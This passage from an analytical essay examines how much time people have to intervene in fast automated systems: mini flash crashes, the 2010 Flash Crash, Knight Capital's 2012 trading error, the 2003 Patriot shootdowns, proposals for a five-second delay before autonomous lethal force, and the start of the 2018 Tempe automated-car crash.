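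*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes these jumps to American rules on how orders travel between exchanges. It studied 5,140 jumps from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010, using the same definition as Johnson's team. The average jump took 413 milliseconds and 19 trades, and moved the price by 2.45 per cent. The same share trades on many exchanges in the United States, and a rule forbids trading at a worse price while another exchange displays a better one. But the rule protects only the best price at each exchange, not the orders waiting there at worse prices.

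Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00. The next buyers at B will take 5,000 shares at $19.99, while the next buyers at A offer $19.80 and then $19.60. A trader with 1,000 shares to sell can send 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and the other 900 to A. The price at A drops to $19.80 and then $19.60, although buyers at B would have paid $19.99. Traders do this with an intermarket sweep order, a marked order that an exchange can fill at once without checking prices elsewhere.

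On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6 per cent, in less than 400 milliseconds on the New York Stock Exchange. The last 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweeps, and the price returned immediately to its earlier level. Golub and colleagues attributed 67.85 per cent of the jumps they studied to sweep orders and another 4.64 per cent to exchanges' automatic routing, and left the rest unclassified. About 87 per cent of the trades in an average jump were sweeps. They cite research that put sweeps at 32 per cent of volume on 6 May 2010, the day of a much larger market crash. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that sweeps were unusually common in jumps.

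Johnson's team had argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally frequent, whereas some rules, such as those on short selling, affect only falls. That argument does not apply to sweep orders, which can drive a price up as easily as down. Golub and colleagues still suspected high-frequency traders of sending them, partly because the jumps were so fast and partly because ordinary investors cannot use such orders. The second reason is stronger, since a single order from a slow trader can also execute quickly.

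Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for the effect of single orders in 5,529 jumps in the share prices of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that many small orders would move the best available price in small steps, whereas one large order would move it all at once. They found a single step of at least 0.5 per cent in 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one step met the full 0.8 per cent threshold.

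This is good evidence that many jumps did not need a chain of machines reacting to one another. It is not conclusive, because the best price also moves suddenly when traders cancel their offers, and the data were timed only to the nearest second. The state of the order book clearly mattered, though. Braun and colleagues found many empty price levels in the book for Goldman Sachs, which had 124 jumps in 2008, but few in the book for Apple, which had nine.

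Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with more precise data on 100 heavily traded shares. They cite the earlier work as showing that a large order triggered 60 per cent of jumps, though the measurements support only a narrower claim. They counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 jumps, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, which the researchers connect with a short squeeze, a rush of buying by investors who had bet on falling prices. Excluding those 444, 2021 still had almost twice as many jumps as 2014.

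Several patterns point to thin order books. The spread, which is the difference between the best buying and selling prices, widened before the jumps began. The largest moves in the best price tended to come with small trading volumes, which suggests that few trades were needed to cause them. Most jumps came just after the main trading session opened or after it closed, when offers are building up or disappearing. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that traders cancel offers and leave gaps in the book, and that an ordinary order then pushes the price across a gap. Any kind of trader can cancel offers or place such an order, so in their view it does not matter whether people or machines were responsible.

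That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they could not see cancellations or who was trading. Fast machines may also thin the order book by cancelling offers. In London, firms won about 10 per cent of the microsecond races by cancelling an offer before anyone could take it. Golub and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of the jumps they studied, no trade took place at the prices on the public data feed, apparently because traders had cancelled those offers and the feed had not yet shown the change. A slow seller relying on the feed would have expected to find buyers who had already withdrawn.

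The change in the number of jumps over time is inconclusive. Jumps lasting up to two seconds, the limit that Braun and colleagues used, occurred about 5.8 times per company per year in 2007 and 2008, 5.9 times in 2014 and 15.6 times in 2021. But the financial crisis raised the first figure and the short squeeze raised the last, and the studies covered different sets of companies.

Large orders and thin order books are therefore the better-supported explanation for many of the jumps, and fast cancellation may have contributed by thinning the books. To measure how much it contributed, researchers would need records of the moments around the jumps that, like the London ones, include every cancellation and every trader's identity.

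Nobody could have stopped a jump once it had begun, whatever its cause. The average jump in Golub's data lasted about 0.4 seconds, roughly the time a glass takes to fall from a table. But the cause affects how much time people have to act beforehand. If a jump starts with a person's large order, that person can split the order into smaller ones or check the order book before sending it. If algorithms trigger one another, people may have no such chance.

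### Recovery and lasting harm

Many prices recovered quickly, but not all. Braun and colleagues followed the next 100 trades after each jump. In about a quarter of the jumps, the price had made up at least 80 per cent of the change after a single trade. Fewer than 40 per cent reversed completely, and about 30 per cent reversed by less than a fifth. Henrichs and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in 2014 and 2021, except that spikes were less likely than crashes to reverse in 2021, perhaps because traders expected prices to keep rising.

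A recovery also does not by itself compensate anyone who sold at the bottom. A person who sold ABK shares at the end of their 25-millisecond crash received 14 per cent less than the price just before the crash, even if the next buyer paid the old price.

Other traders also paid more for a short time after a jump. In Golub's data, the average spread between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24 per cent of the share price in the minute before a jump to 0.58 per cent in the minute after it. A trader pays about half the spread on each purchase or sale, so the cost of the spread on a $10,000 purchase rose from about $12 to $29. The number of shares that buyers bid for at the best price also fell by 19 per cent, and the number that sellers offered fell by 9 per cent.

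The harm was much greater when BATS, an American exchange company, first sold its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012. Golub and colleagues report that the price fell from $15.25 to a small fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, as a series of sweep orders executed on the rival exchange Nasdaq. The shares stopped trading indefinitely later that day, and people intervened only after the offering had failed.

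People have a better chance of intervening when jumps come in a series. The 444 jumps in American Airlines shares came on average every minute or two. Nobody could have stopped a jump once it started, but a trader who noticed the first few had time to withdraw an algorithm or cancel a large order before many of the others.

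## Trading failures that lasted minutes: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Two of the best-known failures of automated trading lasted minutes rather than fractions of a second, so people had time to notice them while they were happening. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes.

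### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the Flash Crash and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary.

The crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. News of the European debt crisis had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m., unfilled offers to buy E-Mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

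The company set its algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would try to sell about 9,000 in the next. But high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, then sold them on, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few long-term investors were buying. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time.

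*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) gives more precise times for the end of the fall. Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market. The times below are in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini price falls by about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. |
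| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, the last 6 of them in 5 milliseconds, and reaches 1,056. An automatic halt begins. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the market reopens at 1,056.75. |
| About 2:48 | The price reaches 1,097. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes. |
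| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

At the lowest point, unfilled buy orders totalled about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell 1.7 per cent in the last 15 seconds, with roughly 70 per cent of that drop in the final half-second. A person watching the screen could have started to react in that half-second, but not worked out what was happening.

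The regulators' staff gave the algorithm a central role, but the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much, judging by their own figures. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of what long-term sellers as a group had sold. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, at more than twice the earlier rate, and the price rose anyway because buyers had come back. The fund company could also have suspended the algorithm during the 13 minutes before the low.

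### Why a five-second halt helped

CME's automatic halt, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders. Investors limit their losses by placing stop orders to sell, which take effect automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop orders accounted for the roughly 400 contracts sold in the last 5 milliseconds of the fall.

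During the five-second halt, CME's computers stopped matching buyers with sellers but kept accepting orders. With no trades there was no new price, so no more stop orders could take effect, and offers to buy had time to build up. The halt lasted a thousand times as long as the final 5-millisecond drop, which was ample time for a trading program to enter an order and enough for a person who already wanted to buy. A buyer didn't need to know why the market had fallen, only that the contracts looked cheap at 1,056. The halt began automatically, so human reaction time did not delay it.

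The price turned as soon as trading resumed, which is good evidence that the halt helped, but it is one event and Donohue was defending his own company's market. Individual shares offer a rough comparison. The New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading in a share, but orders then went to other exchanges. It slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the share reached its low 83 seconds later. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and 104 seconds later someone sold Accenture shares for one cent each. Donohue's third example, 3M, does not fit his argument, because by his own times the share reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it.

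Individual shares also lost buyers because many firms' trading systems paused together at about 2:45. The firms had programmed them to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Staff then had to consider whether the prices were real, how much their firms had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. A few firms went back to trading by hand, but with nearly ten times the usual volume they could follow only some of their shares. Many others withdrew completely.

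Each firm had good reason to pause, but together their pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. CME's halt, by contrast, stopped both buying and selling. In the share market, sell orders met "stub quotes", which dealers set far from the normal price and post only because the rules require them to quote something. Some trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $20 had to accept the loss, because that price was only 50 per cent away.

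### Circuit breakers since 2010

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, set to halt all share trading after falls of 10, 20 or 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index. None of them took effect on 6 May. According to Donohue, the index fell by just under 10 per cent, and at that time of day only a 20 per cent fall would have triggered a halt.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price had moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause took effect only after the price had moved. The exchanges then proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a set range of prices. The SEC made it permanent in 2019.

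The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out how the rule works. Computers average the prices of trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, then set a band on either side of it. The reference changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. The width of the band depends on the type of share and its previous closing price:

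| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares, and some funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 per cent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 per cent, whichever is less |

These bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. For the last 25 minutes, they double for everything in the first group and for the cheaper shares in the second.

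Suppose the reference price of a large company's shares is $25. The band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, so no exchange may execute a trade at $23.74. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Trading in the share then stops for five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, traders buy the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers.

Fifteen seconds is ample time for an algorithm to react, and enough for a trader who is already following the share. Five minutes lets people check the news and their own positions. However, the bands stop only large moves. They would have blocked most of the 26 per cent rise in SMCI shares in 25 milliseconds, but they would have allowed ABK's 14 per cent fall, because the band for a share at its price is 20 per cent.

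In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states, so most limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause. This is consistent with the rule calming the market, but some of these price moves would have ended anyway, and the counts do not show what prices did next. The exchanges say in a 2026 filing with the SEC that they believe the rule has reduced the harm from sudden price moves, but they are not independent judges because they run it.

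The prospect of a halt could also make a fall worse. A trader who expects trading to stop at $23.75 may sell at $24 to avoid being stuck with the shares for five minutes. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes the price to the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. Counting limit states cannot show whether this happened, because a share that reached its band might have done so anyway.

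A better test would compare how much people sell after equal falls when the band is near and far away. The wider bands at the end of the day allow such a comparison. A fall of 4 per cent leaves a large company's share close to its limit at 3:30 but well short of it at 3:40, although traders may behave differently near the close for other reasons. The magnet effect is probably weaker for CME's Stop Logic, because traders cannot easily predict a halt that depends on other people's stop orders, and being unable to sell for five seconds is a much smaller worry.

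Night trading has looser protection. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major exchanges would start overnight sessions on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands from 9:00 pm to 4:00 am. For most shares, the lower limit is 20 per cent below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and had a last price of $52 at 7:45 pm could therefore trade between $40 and $62.40 all night.

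Overnight, the bands still block extreme prices instantly, but hitting a limit does not automatically pause trading. People have to decide whether to stop it. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading in it for the rest of the night session.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in American listed shares. Its failure began with a software installation mistake, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

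One of Knight's systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program, which meant Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

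In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would now start the new function, but on any server without the new code it would still start Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

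At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, although they gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning before the first unwanted trade.

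When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

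Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 of the companies, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) said the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

### Where the 45 minutes went

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the monitoring program did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

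Diagnosis took much longer. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. SMARS kept trading while they looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders carrying the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Knight's staff noticed the positions at the open, so most of the 45 minutes probably went on diagnosis, including the failed fix, although the SEC did not time each step. Stopping the orders need not have taken long, but Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system.

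Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second over the 45 minutes. The true rate varied, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $43,000 in the 250 milliseconds that a simple human reaction takes, or less than 0.01 per cent of the total.

If Knight had lost money at the average rate, disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and after five minutes to about $51 million. Knight had survived a loss of nearly $7.5 million from a different software error the previous October. Staff could have disconnected the system once they recognised that it was trading wildly, without first finding the fault. They may have been reluctant, since SMARS carried at least 1 per cent of American share trading and disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders.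 By contrast, even a trader ready to press a stop button could have done very little in the last half-second of the Flash Crash.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

US rules already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. These pre-trade limits act before an order reaches the market, whereas Knight's monitoring program only displayed trades that had already happened.

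Either kind of limit could have stopped Power Peg. SMARS could have compared the orders it sent with the orders it had received, and blocked any that exceeded what the customer had asked for. A limit on the total position would have worked even without a check for duplicates. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect in about one second, and a block at $200 million in about 80 seconds.

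Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. In that review, it listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

A kill switch lets a firm stop its trading at once when pre-trade limits have failed or nobody foresaw the problem. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have pre-trade limits on price, value and volume, and a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their waiting orders. Cancelling waiting orders would not have been enough at Knight. SMARS kept sending new ones, so staff would also have had to disconnect it.

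A kill switch cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, and someone still has to decide to use it. Knight could have made that decision in advance by telling staff to disconnect SMARS whenever the account passed its limit and they could not explain why. They could then have looked for the missing code without losing another $10 million every minute.

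## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the five-second proposal

Air defence crews have far less time than Knight's staff had, and they cannot reverse a mistaken shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks aircraft and missiles, a computer that classifies them, and launchers that fire interceptor missiles. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe its two modes in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator vetoes the decision in time.

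### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

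The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. When they got no reply, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

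The computer's criteria were very broad because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have based them on what Iraq was known to have. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war. Any such alarm at a Patriot battery was therefore false, although the crew could not have known this on the third day of the air campaign.

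The Patriot crew had few ways to check the computer's classification. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft could also reply with a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, and a power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them what other radars could see. The board considered that a crew with this wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a reply.

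### How long the crew had

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. It cites *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, but *Patriot Wars* does not give that figure. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, repeats the one-minute figure and adds, without a source, that three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the Tornado's destruction. The three minutes would include the interceptor's flight. Cummings and colleagues say that operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch in automatic mode, but this describes the system in general.

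The board's figure is the most reliable, because its members had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. One minute is 240 times as long as a simple human reaction. That was plenty of time to decide not to press a button, but perhaps too little to reach headquarters through another unit and get an answer.

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited to fire. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had represented a real missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

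### Trust in the machine

The crew's training gave them little reason to spend the minute questioning the system. The Ministry of Defence summary describes Patriot crews as trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

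The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered this training suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Even a very accurate computer could produce many false alarms, because there were about 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would correctly identify about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights, yet about half of its missile alarms would be false. Patriot had performed well against real missiles, with eight interceptions and a ninth probable one, but a crew could not judge from that record how likely the next alarm was to be real.

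Hawley traces part of the problem to the system's design. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Automatic firing was reasonable for Safeguard, whose computer was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on automation in a 1992 working paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

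Misplaced trust and missing information seem to have contributed more to the Tornado's loss than lack of time did. With another minute, the Patriot crew might have seen the symbol change, but their doctrine told them to fire early, so they might not have used the extra time. A crew that expected false alarms and had a working data link could have done much more in the minute available.

### The F/A-18

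After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check the computer's decisions. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

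Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that military investigators traced the shootdown of a Navy jet to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley attributes it more to design and training. The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this judgement relied on hindsight.

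The ability to abort matters because it gives people time to intervene after a launch. In this case, though, the director had not meant to launch anything and first had to realise what had happened. The commanders' precaution had given people time before the launch, but it failed because the person who could end the delay misunderstood what would happen when it ended.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, and Hawley says the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

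The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Defences against incoming munitions

Some defences leave even less time than Patriot does. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, act in milliseconds, according to ARI. C-RAM systems, which shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, fire within seconds of detecting them. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, can also select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

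A grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away, travelling at 200 metres per second, would arrive in half a second. A soldier would need about half of that time just to begin reacting, before judging whether the object was a grenade. A missile detected three kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres per second would arrive in ten seconds. An alert operator might have time to veto a shot, but every second of waiting would leave fewer chances to hit the missile.

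People can control such a system by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at, but they cannot usefully approve each shot. The lack of approval for each shot is easier to accept when the weapon can hit only fast objects close to what it protects. A false alarm could still injure people nearby, but the system is unlikely to destroy a distant aircraft. Patriot's interceptors reach much farther, so a wrong classification can kill people who pose no danger to the battery.

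### Five seconds before firing

ARI has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. An operator could use the time to examine the recommendation and stop a mistaken attack. Commanders could waive the delay when necessary for a mission, but they would have to notify Congress. ARI would also exempt defences against incoming munitions, including C-RAM and vehicle protection systems. The rule would make human involvement the default and make the military justify removing it.

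The five-second figure comes partly from research on how long people need to understand traffic before taking back control of an automated car. As ARI summarises it, people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding, which keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds is halfway between the two. ARI calls it a minimum and says that dangerous or ambiguous situations may need longer.

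The evidence from driving applies only partly to air defence. A driver looks directly at a road and familiar objects, and mainly needs to work out where the other vehicles are and how they are moving. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has already classified and has to judge whether the classification is wrong, but the information needed to judge that may not be on the screen at all. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have studied its symbol for seven seconds without learning that the aircraft's identification system had failed.

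An operator who has been following the airspace closely might react faster than a driver who has been looking away, because the operator already understands much of the situation. But operators may have many targets to assess. If 20 recommendations arrive together and the same five seconds apply to all of them, a single operator has an average of 250 milliseconds for each. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those supervising eight or 12.

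The driving research is therefore good evidence that windows of one or two seconds are too short, but weaker evidence that five seconds are enough. ARI's evidence for an upper limit is weaker still. ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions on a display made it harder to tell friend from foe, but those delays gave people old information. If the display keeps updating during a pause before firing, people have more time to look at current information, so the pause need not have the same effect.

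The Patriot shootdowns cast doubt on whether five seconds would be enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, 12 times the proposed minimum. ARI acknowledges that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft, and that operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

The exemption for incoming munitions is another problem, because Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the false track on 2 April as a ballistic missile. If the exemption depended on the computer's classification, the five-second rule would have covered neither shot. Congress could avoid this by exempting particular weapons, such as Trophy, instead of anything a computer identifies as a munition, but Patriot crews would then need a waiver to respond faster to real missiles.

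### Losing the fight or starting one

The main military objection is that an enemy whose weapons have no such delay could fire first. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on checking every shot could be overwhelmed. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres in five seconds, so the delay might leave a battery no time to fire again if its first interceptor misses.

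This is a strong argument for exempting some defences, but it applies less well to planned attacks. If a weapon takes several minutes to reach a building or a ship, a five-second delay before launch rarely changes the result. ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that in many cases a person could authorise targets without adding much delay. Jamming is a harder problem because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. A commander must either keep it from attacking or accept beforehand that nobody will be able to stop it.

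Other critics worry more about what happens when both sides automate. Scharre calls fighting that escalates faster than people can control it a "flash war", by analogy with a flash crash. One country's system might misidentify a patrol as an attack and fire. The other's might detect the shot and fire back, and each reply would seem to confirm that the threat was real. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone and cancel some trades afterwards, but no authority can halt two hostile armies, and deaths cannot be reversed.

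A small part of this sequence occurred in Iraq. According to Cummings and colleagues, two days after the Tornado's loss an American F-16 pilot was warned that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft, and fired a missile in self-defence. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The pilot decided to fire, and the exchange went no further. The incident shows that an automatic warning can provoke an attack between forces on the same side, but not that such attacks would escalate into a war.

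The flash war argument depends on what countries authorise their machines to do. A vehicle protection system that destroys a grenade does not attack the soldier who fired it, so two such systems could not fight each other. The danger is greater when a machine is allowed to retaliate against the aircraft, ship or missile site that appears to have fired. Governments can reduce that danger by automating interception and leaving retaliation to people.

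A five-second pause would do little once such an exchange had begun. If both sides paused before every shot, they could still fire 12 times a minute, while their leaders might need much longer to work out who had fired first. If only American weapons paused, the other side could fire even faster. The pause would be more useful before the first shot, when an operator might still recognise a false alarm.

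### US policy and the UN talks

US policy sets no minimum time for human review. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The January 2023 version, which ARI treats as current in its 2026 report, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not prohibit such weapons, but it includes safeguards on testing, displays and operators' control. ARI argues that the military could comply even if an operator only glanced at a recommendation, or if nobody approved it.

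Patriot's history gives some support to ARI's concern about vague wording. Hawley writes that air and missile defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials could consider the requirement met with little more than a person at the control station. A time limit would be easier to enforce, but an operator could still sit through the five seconds without checking anything.

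International talks have not produced binding rules either. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft agreement on autonomous weapons due by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cited as evidence of broad support for international controls.

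The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one.

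## Automated driving: the Tempe crash and experiments on taking back control

ARI's five-second proposal draws on research into how people take back control of automated cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video recordings.

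### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
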